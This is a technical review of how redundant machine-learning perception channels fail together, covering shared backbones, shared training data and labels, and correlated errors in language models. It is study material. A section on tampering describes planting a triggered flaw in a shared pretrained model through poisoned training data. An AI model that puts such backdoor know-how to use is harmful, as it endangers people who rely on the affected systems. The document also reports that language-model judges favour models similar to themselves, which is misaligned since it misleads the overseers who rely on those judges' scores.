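The correlation remains in every group, but this doesn't prove that the networks share a flaw, because entropy measures how certain the networks are, not how likely they are to be wrong. A group of confidently classified letters might contain many that every network gets right and a few that every network gets wrong. Difficulty would then vary as much as possible within the group, and the correlation would be 1. Wrong labels would have this effect. If someone labelled a clear "u" as a "v", both networks would confidently answer "u" and the test would record a joint failure.

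Confident joint errors matter for safety whatever their cause. A system that slows down when its channels are uncertain gets no warning from them.

### Training networks to make different errors

A developer can also try to use training to remove the correlation. Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a score for how wrong its answers are. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together to classify letters, and added a second term to the loss. When one network misclassified a letter, this term penalised the other for assigning probability to the same wrong answer.

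With a moderate weight on the new term, the correlation fell to about 0.5. The accuracy of the pair's combined answer, obtained by adding the two networks' probabilities, rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. With the heaviest weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. Two equally reliable networks with that accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 would fail together on about 14% of letters, twice as often as the ordinary pair. Even with no correlation, they would fail together on 7.8%.

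The moderate weight also reduced the correlation mainly where it was already lower. The correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least certain group of letters but stayed at 0.99 or above in the three most certain groups.

One reason may be that the new term discourages the networks from making the same error but not from making different errors on the same input. If the first network reads a "g" as a "q", the second avoids the penalty by reading it as a "y", although both are wrong. Another term, which penalised the correlation of the errors directly, produced negative correlations but improved the networks' joint performance even less.

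Larger groups also gained little. Five ordinary letter networks all failed together on about 4% of letters, whereas independent networks with similar accuracy would all fail on two or three letters in a million. The extra term reduced the 4% to 3% at one weight. At ten times that weight, the rate rose to 7%, and one of the five networks was right on only 39% of letters.

### Simulated second sensors

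Giving each network a different input had a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and gave each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. The average error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five letter networks that all saw the same image. The individual digit networks failed on 18% to 30% of digits, and all five failed together on about 3%. The best single network therefore failed about six times as often as the group, compared with about twice as often for letters.

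Even at a pairwise correlation of 0.24, all five networks failed together on about 30 times as many digits as the roughly 0.09% expected if their failures had been independent. Training the networks to differ brought no further benefit here.

The views are a rough substitute for sensors. All five come from one clean digital model, without rain, glare or dirt that could affect them together, so the measured correlation is probably too low. But a camera and a radar differ physically in ways that two camera angles do not, so the measured correlation could be too high for such a pair.

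### Other comparisons of image classifiers

A larger change of architecture than adding one layer might reduce error correlation more. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compared a convolutional network with other neural networks and with two quite different learning methods: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them. All of the models were trained on the same 60,000 handwritten digits. The joint failures and correlations below are derived from Machida's published counts for 10,000 test digits, of which the convolutional network misclassified 109.

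| Partner of the convolutional network | Partner fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Network without convolutions | 155 | 56 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 3.2 | 0.45 |

The forest works very differently from the convolutional network, yet their errors are about as correlated as those of the convolutional network and a deeper version of it. The forest is less accurate than the deeper version, so it shares nearly twice as many failures with the convolutional network. A majority vote of the convolutional network, the forest and the support vector machine failed on 193 digits, 84 more than the convolutional network alone. Machida did not train a second copy of the convolutional network with a different seed, so the experiment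 cannot show how much of the difference in errors is due to the change of method and how much would have arisen by chance.

On 2,520 Belgian traffic signs, changing the method did reduce the error correlation, from 0.65 with the deeper network to 0.48 with the forest. The less correlated pair again failed together more often, on 114 signs compared with 96 for the other pair.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, with one and two layers, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other methods, such as forests. The study trained the models on 2,000 images and tested them on only 500. It also used a different correlation measure, φ_K, so its values can't be used in the formula for joint failures.

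Transformers are a newer kind of network that relates all parts of an image to each other from the first layer. In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida combined one with two convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the best three-model system classified 98.67% of images correctly, and the transformer alone 98.69%. If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 99.8%. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, the best system reached 93.7% and the transformer alone 91.8%. Adding the other two models therefore improved accuracy only on CIFAR-100, where the transformer was less dominant.

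Error correlation may depend on how models are trained as well as on their structure. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image models whose training differed by varying degrees, from a new random start to a different dataset. Combining the features learned by two models improved classification accuracy more when their training differed more, which suggests that each had learned something the other lacked. However, the improvement doesn't show how often both models fail together.

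### Comparing networks with people

When two networks fail on the same images, the images may be hard, or the networks may share a flaw. One way to tell is to show the same images to a different kind of observer. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) did this with 16 convolutional networks and ten people. The test images were deliberately strange and included line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories.

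The study measured error consistency, κ. Let c be the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected from independent observers with the same accuracies. Then

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

For the letter networks without shared training images, c is 0.922 and e is 0.814, so κ is 0.58. κ equals the error correlation when two observers have the same failure rate, as these networks do. When the rates differ, κ is closer to zero than the correlation.

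In all three tests, networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. κ between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. The images that were hard for networks were thus mostly not the ones that were hard for people, so inherent difficulty cannot be the main reason the networks failed together on them. All the networks used convolutions and had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Either the architecture or the training data could be the source of the shared errors. The result might differ for ordinary road images, on which people and networks may both fail when a pedestrian is barely visible.

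### Language models from different developers

Large language models make it possible to compare developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

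When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Some pairs were far above average. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

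The study then used regression to relate agreement to the characteristics of each pair of models. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Accuracy was more strongly related to agreement on the second leaderboard. There, two models from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors if both had average accuracy, and on about 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. These are associations and may not be causal, because architectures and developers were not randomly assigned to models.

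Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that one developer's related models would not inflate the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

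Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as κ. It replaces c with the probability that the two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. It replaces e with the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA therefore counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, whereas error consistency counts them as agreeing because both are wrong.

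Shared errors also make a model worse at checking another model's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that, even after adjusting for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

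### Tempting answers and wrong answer keys

Uniform random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on multiple-choice questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two such models choosing independently will agree 54% of the time, not the 33% expected from uniform choice. An average agreement of 60% may therefore reflect the questions as much as the models. CAPA has the same problem because it also assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

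Errors in the answer key could produce the trend with accuracy even if the models shared no flaws. In a hypothetical example, 3% of questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and every model gives the true answer to these. On the rest, models fail independently and choose their wrong answers at random from three options. Two models that each fail on 40% of the correctly marked questions would give the same answer in 44% of their joint errors. For two models that each fail on only 10%, the figure would be 84%, because most of their joint errors come from the faulty key.

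Goel and colleagues examined whether question difficulty explains the trend. They found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, though they call the analysis preliminary. Their analysis doesn't rule out the effect in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because Goel and colleagues' baseline for independence is a model that answers a random subset of questions correctly, as if all questions were equally hard.

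### Forecasts and unpredictable outcomes

The highest error correlation between models from different developers comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that estimate minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77.

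Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

A high correlation between models' errors does not by itself show that the models share a mistake, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of heads for a set of fair coin tosses, and each estimate is 50% plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The forecasters share no mistake, but both estimates are too low when a coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation would be even higher if the forecasters were more accurate, with smaller random errors.

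Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The average squared error of the Metaculus community's forecasts was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the community's error was unavoidable, three models with entirely separate misjudgements would still have an average error correlation of about 0.52. The other 0.25 of the measured correlation would be evidence of shared misjudgement. The shared misjudgement could be smaller, because the community may have had information that all three models lacked.

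All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is evidence of a shared flaw that the correlation doesn't capture, because a correlation measures only variation around each model's own average.

The same difficulty arises whenever models are scored against a shared reference that may be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and correlated the differences between their ratings and a person's. If that person rated a résumé too low, every model's rating of it would appear too high.

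### What each measure can show

| Measure | Does it correct for accuracy? | Does it distinguish different wrong answers? | Does it separate shared flaws from hard items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | Yes, but its maximum is below 1 if failure rates differ | No | No |
| Error consistency (κ) | Yes, with the same limitation | No | Only by comparison with another kind of observer |
| Agreement when both err | Partly; faulty answer keys can make it rise with accuracy | Yes | No |
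| CAPA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correlation of forecast errors | No; it can rise as forecasts improve | Does not apply | No, and it includes unpredictable outcomes |

A one-out-of-two system can fail because its channels share a flaw or because the input is too hard for both, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If a pedestrian is invisible in the camera image, retraining will not help, but a different sensor might. If the pedestrian is visible but both networks have learned not to detect people in the pedestrian's posture, different training data could fix the problem.

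Measuring whether two detectors agree on the wrong answer is of little use for missed objects, because detectors that miss the same pedestrian both report an empty space and so agree by definition.

### From classifiers to perception channels

Most of the image classifiers above fail on 1% to 30% of inputs, but a braking channel would have to fail far less often. The error correlation could rise or fall as channels improve.

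Error correlation may fall as channels fail less often. Suppose each channel has a hidden score for every demand and fails when the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the error correlation is about 0.65 when each channel fails on 10% of demands, but about 0.44 when each fails on 0.1%. The image experiments fit this loosely. The correlation between convolutional networks trained on the same data was about 0.7 on letters, where 9% of answers were wrong, 0.65 on traffic signs, where about 6% were wrong, and 0.46 on digits, where about 1% were wrong. But the tasks and networks differed, so failure rate may not be the reason.

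Better training could equally raise the error correlation, if it removes the errors that only one channel makes and leaves the shared ones. The remaining failures would then be almost entirely joint. For example, if the two letter networks that shared no training images stopped making the errors unique to each, each would fail only on the 6.5% of letters that both now get wrong, and the correlation would be 1. The language-model results suggest such a rise, although faulty answer keys and tempting wrong options may account for some of the trend, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested.

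The tasks also differ from driving. A classifier names one centred letter or object, while a detector has to find an unknown number of objects, often over many frames. The closest evidence comes from Nagao and Machida's simulated-town study, in which the YOLOv8n detector still got 19% of objects wrong. The values here should therefore not go directly into a safety analysis, but they do rule out assuming independence by default for learned channels that see the same input, including channels with different architectures, seeds or developers.

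Detecting strong dependence between a particular pair of channels takes much less data than showing that their dependence is weak. Suppose channel A fails once in 1,000 demands, and a test of 20,000 demands records 20 of its failures. If channel B also failed on 10 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of A's failures that B repeats would run from 27% to 73%. That interval is wide, but even its lower end is hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% expected if B failed independently of A at the same rate.

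## Shared pretrained models

Two suppliers can build pedestrian detectors from the same downloaded backbone, even if the detectors have different names, training images and accuracy figures. The shared backbone is then a coupling factor. A backbone converts an image into features, which are the numbers the rest of the network uses to compute its output. Fine-tuning keeps or adjusts these features, so both channels can inherit a flaw that existed before either supplier collected any images.

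An ordinary parts inventory can easily miss a shared pretrained model, because it may list cameras, processors and software libraries but not the model each component's weights came from. If two suppliers fine-tune every layer of the same model, their weight files will differ throughout, and neither supplier may know which model the other started from. Reuse is also common. BERT, a pretrained language model, had 24 million downloads in a single month of 2022, according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of whether separate systems fail the same people.

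### What a shared backbone adds

A shared backbone makes joint failures more likely, just as a shared data set does in the extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives the general inequality. For an input x, let q_B(x) be the probability that a channel fine-tuned from backbone B fails on it, and let E be the average over the backbones that suppliers might have chosen. If the fine-tuning runs are independent, k channels on one shared backbone all fail with probability E[q_B(x)ᵏ]. With separately trained backbones, they all fail with probability (E[q_B(x)])ᵏ, which is never larger.

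Suppose one backbone in ten represents wheelchair users poorly, and a channel built on it misses half of them. A channel built on any other backbone misses 1%. On average, two channels with separate backbones both miss a wheelchair user 0.35% of the time, and two with a shared backbone both miss 2.5% of the time. In a particular vehicle with a shared backbone, the rate is not that average but 25% if the backbone is poor and 0.01% if it is good. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds doesn't change the backbone.

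Measurements of this effect are harder to find than theory about it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* found that models fine-tuned from the same backbone had related performance, but this is weak evidence because the study compared average error rates on different datasets. The result shows that some backbones are better starting points, not that two channels fail on the same image.

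### Features the backbone never learned

If a supplier freezes the backbone and trains only a new final layer, that layer cannot separate two images with the same features. Two channels that share the backbone and are built this way will both confuse them. Training the whole network removes this strict limit, but there is no general theory of what the network can then learn. In the simple linear model of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), a feature with zero strength at the end of pretraining stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. By contrast, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that small non-linear networks can learn a missing feature while keeping the useful ones they already have. Practical backbones are much larger than either model.

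*Position* (2025) located the limit in one vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by fine-tuning it in five ways that differed in which parts they updated. Only the versions that updated the vision encoder, which produces the image features, improved substantially, and even those gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. Two suppliers who froze that encoder and trained only their own later layers would therefore have had little chance of correcting its weaknesses on these tasks.

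Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, mapped where in an image vision encoders are weak. They showed the encoders grids of coloured cells and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover each cell's colour from the frozen features. They tested the published SigLIP2 encoder and a version that had been trained further for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. On grids of 32 by 32 cells, the further training raised the probe's accuracy from 75% to 100%. On grids of 64 by 64, accuracy rose only from 47% to 55%. Some weak regions mostly disappeared, but many remained in similar places. The two sizes of SigLIP2 that Qwen3-VL models use, which have the same design and pretraining data, also shared their main blind spots.

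This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Qwen's developers also changed how the encoder represents position. Results from tiny coloured squares also may not apply to pedestrians. If a detector did have blind spots in particular parts of the image, two cameras pointing in slightly different directions might help even with a shared backbone, because a pedestrian in the weak region of one image could fall outside it in the other.

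After a joint miss, the backbone's features may still contain the information. On grids of 12 by 12 cells, the full Qwen3-VL model got only 35% of cells right, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours, although the probe could read every cell from its encoder on much denser grids. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) found unused information inside the DINOv2 backbone. Depending on the dataset, classifiers on its earlier layers were right about 18% to 76% of the images that a classifier on the last layer got wrong. Some of this may be luck, since many layers each had a chance to be right and the recovery was generally greater on datasets with fewer classes. An analyst can still use a probe to decide where to look for a remedy. If the probe detects the pedestrian in the backbone's features, the suppliers can work on the later layers. If it doesn't, at least one channel probably needs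 its backbone retrained or replaced.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A backbone may also learn a feature and rely on it wrongly. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, used a linear classifier to explain why fine-tuning can leave such a bias in place. The classifier multiplies an input x by weights w, and a function σ turns the result into a probability. For an example with label y, each training step changes w in proportion to

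(σ(w·x) − y) x.

Every change is a multiple of a fine-tuning example. If a feature never appears in those examples, its weight stays as pretraining left it.

Deep networks showed similar behaviour. For networks trained on ImageNet, a yellow circle is strong evidence of a tennis ball. CIFAR-10 has no tennis-ball class, yet networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to a yellow circle overlaid on the test images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of cats and dogs without people. The presence of people still influenced the network's answers, even when the researchers retrained every layer.

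Fine-tuning can often correct a pretrained bias if the data address it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly minor changes to the data were enough, often with a negligible effect on performance. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the backbone. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found that the features of backbones pretrained on very large datasets shifted less, while a small network mostly took on the biases of the new dataset. Pretraining can even reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned networks relied slightly less on an object's position than networks trained from scratch.

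A supplier can rebalance its data only against biases it knows about, so the biases most likely to remain in both channels are those that neither supplier thought to check for. These experiments measured bias in one model at a time, so they do not show how often two models with the same inherited bias would fail together.

### Joint failures with and without sharing

*Picking on the Same Person* measured joint failures, and its results only partly support the concern about shared backbones. Its image experiment used two tasks, recognising earrings and recognising necklaces in photographs of celebrities. For each task, the researchers trained some networks from scratch, fine-tuned others from CLIP, a backbone pretrained on images and text from the web, and built a third group on frozen CLIP features. They then divided the number of joint failures by the number expected if failures were independent.

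The ratio was highest for the networks trained from scratch, lower for those with frozen CLIP features, and lowest for the fine-tuned ones. The study suggests that the networks trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of the one dataset they shared, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from doing so. Avoiding a shared backbone may therefore be counterproductive if both channels then depend entirely on the same limited data.

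In text classification, where every system used the same backbone, frozen features again gave the highest ratio to independence. Retraining all the weights gave about the same ratio as retraining fewer than one in a thousand of them, so the number of weights two channels share is a poor measure of their coupling. Neither experiment compared channels with the same function, and the ratio doesn't show which pair fails together least often.

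### Disturbed inputs and tampering

Small, deliberately designed disturbances to an image can mislead a network. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that disturbances designed against a vision backbone, without knowledge of its later use, reduced performance on several tasks. Such a disturbance doesn't depend on either supplier's fine-tuning, so it could defeat two channels that share the backbone. To measure the coupling, a tester would need to apply the same disturbance to both channels and to a third channel of similar accuracy built on another backbone. If the two channels have separate cameras, the tester should disturb the physical scene instead of the image file, because each camera will record the disturbance differently.

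Somebody who tampers with a published model or its training data could plant a flaw that both suppliers then download. Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a visible mark to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and comparing networks pretrained on the altered and the original data. They fine-tuned both on several datasets that did not contain the mark. Adding the mark to test images then caused more errors in the networks pretrained on the altered data. Retraining every layer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. When they also spread the mark evenly across the classes in the fine-tuning data, retraining every layer removed the effect, but retraining only the final layer did not.

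A flaw planted in a shared pretrained model could make both channels fail when a particular mark appears in the input. Suppliers who don't know about the mark would have no reason to include it in their tests, so both channels could pass. A beta factor estimated from those tests would not account for tampering, and past demands are little help in estimating how often somebody will use a planted flaw.

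### Two agents with one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied model sharing directly. Their preregistered experiment compared pairing a model with a partner from the same company and with one from a different company. They fixed the hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the results. In each of 18,000 missions, one language-model agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and the second used one of three models, for 6,000 missions each.

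| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small again | 39.4% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, a weaker model from the same company | 39.3% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another company | 37.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

Two instances of the same model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed, compared with 24% expected for independent agents with the same failure rates. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the odds ratio, but choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

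The handoff explains only part of this. In two smaller experiments, agents received the task separately and never saw each other's output, as redundant channels would. In one of them, two instances of Mistral Small still failed together on about 83% of the missions on which either failed. Substituting a different model again lowered the association in both experiments. The effect of using another company's model was less clear. The odds ratio was somewhat lower with the other company's model in all three experiments, but only one difference was statistically significant, and other measures gave conflicting results. The study used only one substitute model from each company, so it can't rule out an effect of company.

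Redundancy may be only slightly better when failures are less strongly associated. Gemma succeeded on only 13% of the missions that the first agent failed, compared with 8% for a second Mistral Small. The substitute models also differed in ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of its ability.

The study, a preprint by independent researchers, used small language models on retail and financial tasks, and the agents failed far more often than a safety channel could be allowed to. The researchers chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results, although their preregistered statistic was also significantly lower with the other company's model than with the same model. Some joint failures may have come from the test itself, since every agent worked under the same tight limits on prompt and answer length. The most important limitation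 for fine-tuned channels is that two instances of one model have identical weights. Two detectors that suppliers fine-tuned separately from one backbone share less, so the 90% figure should not be used for them.

### Different names, common ancestry

Two backbones with different names may still have learned from many of the same web pages. One may also have learned by imitating the other, or both by imitating a third. This method, called distillation, trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. Where the teacher is consistently wrong, training pushes the student towards the same wrong answer.

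A distilled model doesn't always inherit its teacher's flaws. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the InternViT encoder, a teacher with 6 billion parameters and a student with 300 million that InternViT's developers had distilled from the teacher. The two encoders' blind spots differed even before either became part of a vision-language model. On the densest grids, only the student was weak in the middle of the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation preserves the general meaning of an image but loses spatial detail. If so, a student could lack its teacher's positional blind spots and still copy its mistakes about what an object is, though the study tested only for positional blind spots.

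The effect of overlapping web data is harder to isolate. The two sizes of SigLIP2 share blind spots, but they share both architecture and data. Among language models, errors also coincide across developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues found that models became more similar as they became more capable, that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that switching architectures may not be enough to restore diversity. Common data, imitation and the test questions themselves could all contribute. A clean experiment would train several large backbones with the same architecture on overlapping and on separate data, but few organisations could afford it.

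### Evidence of a model's origin

A supplier that says it trained its own model may mean only that it fine-tuned an existing one. To determine whether channels descend from the same pretrained model, an analyst needs records of each channel's development back to random starting weights.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version and cryptographic hash of the downloaded weights | Whether both channels started from the same file |
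| Every earlier model from which those weights came | Whether they share an ancestor further back |
| Any model used as a teacher, or to generate or filter training data | Whether one channel learned from the other's ancestor |
| Sources and collection dates of the pretraining data | How far the backbones' data may overlap |
| Layers frozen, retrained or replaced in fine-tuning | Which inherited features could have changed |
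| Conditions covered by the fine-tuning data | Which inherited biases the supplier could have corrected |

Suppliers who won't share these records with each other could give them to an independent assessor. If the assessor can also inspect the networks' weights, a close numerical match would be strong evidence that the networks started from the same weights, since networks with separate random initializations would not normally match weight for weight.

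An assessor without records or weights has to rely on the components' behaviour. If two components have matching maps of blind spots, or agree unusually often on wrong answers, the assessor has reason to ask whether they share an origin. Different blind spots don't establish separate origins, because the InternViT result shows that a student and its teacher can have quite different ones.

Records of where each channel's pretrained backbone came from help the analyst choose which weaknesses to test in both channels, including any that other users of the same backbone have reported. Even complete records would not show how often the channels fail together. If a supplier will not disclose a backbone's origin, the analyst can calculate the system's failure probability with and without an assumed shared backbone. If the system meets its target only when the backbone is not shared, accepting the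 design depends on obtaining the missing records, unless a joint test of the channels is large enough to provide direct evidence that it meets the target.

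## Shared training data, labelling rules and annotators

Two suppliers who start from unrelated backbones may still train on the same driving dataset or send their recordings to the same labelling company. This can couple their channels in four ways.

| What the channels share | Example of a fault | Does splitting the dataset between the channels remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same examples | In one recording, the boxes lag several frames behind the people | Yes, if each recording goes to only one channel |
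| The same gaps in coverage | The team recorded only in dry months, so nobody in the data holds an umbrella | No, because neither half contains an umbrella |
| The same written labelling rule | The instructions tell annotators to skip people partly hidden behind parked cars | No, because annotators applied the rule to both halves |
| The same annotators or vendor | The instructions are right, but the vendor's staff routinely skip small figures in crowds | No, unless a different vendor labels each half |

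Splitting a dataset between channels protects against individual bad examples and little else. All the frames from a drive have to go to the same channel, because a random split of video frames would put almost the same faulty example in both halves. Splitting also gives each channel fewer examples of rare cases. If the dataset contains 40 people on crutches, each channel learns from about 20, which may be too few.

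In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, the letter-recognition networks' errors were less correlated when the networks trained on separate halves of one dataset. Any gaps, labelling rules and annotator habits in that dataset still affected both networks.

### Audits of standard datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets. They flagged labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted, then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

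| Test set | Items | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The average label error rate over all ten sets was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the model didn't flag. Some of the labels counted as errors were incomplete or disputed rather than plainly wrong. In ImageNet, most workers agreed on a single better label in 1,428 cases, and in another 597 they thought that both the old and the new label applied.

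Most of the label errors were systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to give the official wrong answer and less likely to give the right one. Two large networks could therefore learn the same wrong answer, and the test would score both as correct. Northcutt and colleagues compared the networks' accuracies but did not count how often networks failed together.

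In object detection, the usual labelling error is a missed object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated four datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes, for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). Annotators marked every object they could find, others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts who reviewed samples of the images estimated that the original labels had missed 11% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. Wrong classes were rarer, at about 1% to 4%.

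### Labelling rules in driving datasets

Many of KITTI's labels are missing by convention, because annotators labelled nothing in the areas of each image marked as "don't care" regions. The re-annotation found 17,371 unlabelled objects in the training images, of which only 4,933 lay outside these regions. The omissions are harmless in a benchmark that ignores the regions, but a car must still avoid the people in them.

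KITTI's original labels include 222 seated people, while the re-annotation found 1,030. It is unclear whether the original annotators overlooked the others or left them out on purpose, because Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI and had to write their own after inspecting the labels.

Written rules also differ between datasets, as Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) show in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*. Waymo's annotators left out parked bicycles, while nuImages' annotators labelled every visible bicycle. Waymo's boxes cover only the visible part of an object, while nuImages' boxes include an estimate of the hidden part. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) gives a lidar example, in which nuScenes has labels for traffic cones but SemanticKITTI does not.

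Networks learn these labelling conventions along with the objects. Liao and colleagues observe that a detector's first stage, which proposes regions that might contain an object, reproduces the style of the boxes it was trained on. If the labels put rider and bicycle in one box, its proposals cover both. Two channels trained under Waymo's rule could both learn to treat a parked bicycle as background, even if they used different architectures and recordings.

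### Annotators and labelling companies

Annotators can also make consistent errors even when the labelling rule is good. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a case study of six companies and four research institutes, identified 18 recurring types of error. They include ambiguous instructions, poor hand-offs between organisations, limited review, and annotators who don't know what the labels are for. A vendor with one of these problems could pass it on to every customer, though the study did not test whether different customers received the same errors.

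Customers' own checks may not catch such errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) examined driving labels from vendors. In one scene that had failed an internal audit, 24 objects had no label. The initial audit had missed an unlabelled motorcycle close to the vehicle. In a public dataset from Lyft, 32 of 46 scenes contained errors.

Annotators who work separately can still be biased in the same direction, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who were shown a proposed class for each object with annotators who were not. The proposal raised the share of votes for that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, but not in KITTI.

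### Random faults in a shared training set

One experiment on shared faulty data gives a fairly reassuring result. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021) changed, deleted or duplicated randomly chosen training examples, then trained seven networks with different architectures on the same faulty data and took a majority vote. With 30% of the labels changed in a set of German traffic signs, the vote was right on 91.6% of test images, compared with 89.0% for the best single network and 92.4% for the vote with clean training data. On CIFAR-10, changing 30% of the labels reduced the vote's accuracy from 90.3% to 79.9%, but the best single network reached only 72.7%.

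Voting worked partly because the faults were chosen at random. The sign dataset has 43 classes. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, 70% of the images of a given sign keep the right label and each of the other 42 classes receives about 0.7%. A network that learns the most common label for that sign will still be right. Networks that go wrong tend to choose different answers. In one example with half of the labels changed, four of the seven networks misread a 70 km/h sign but disagreed about what it was, so comparing their answers would have revealed the problem.

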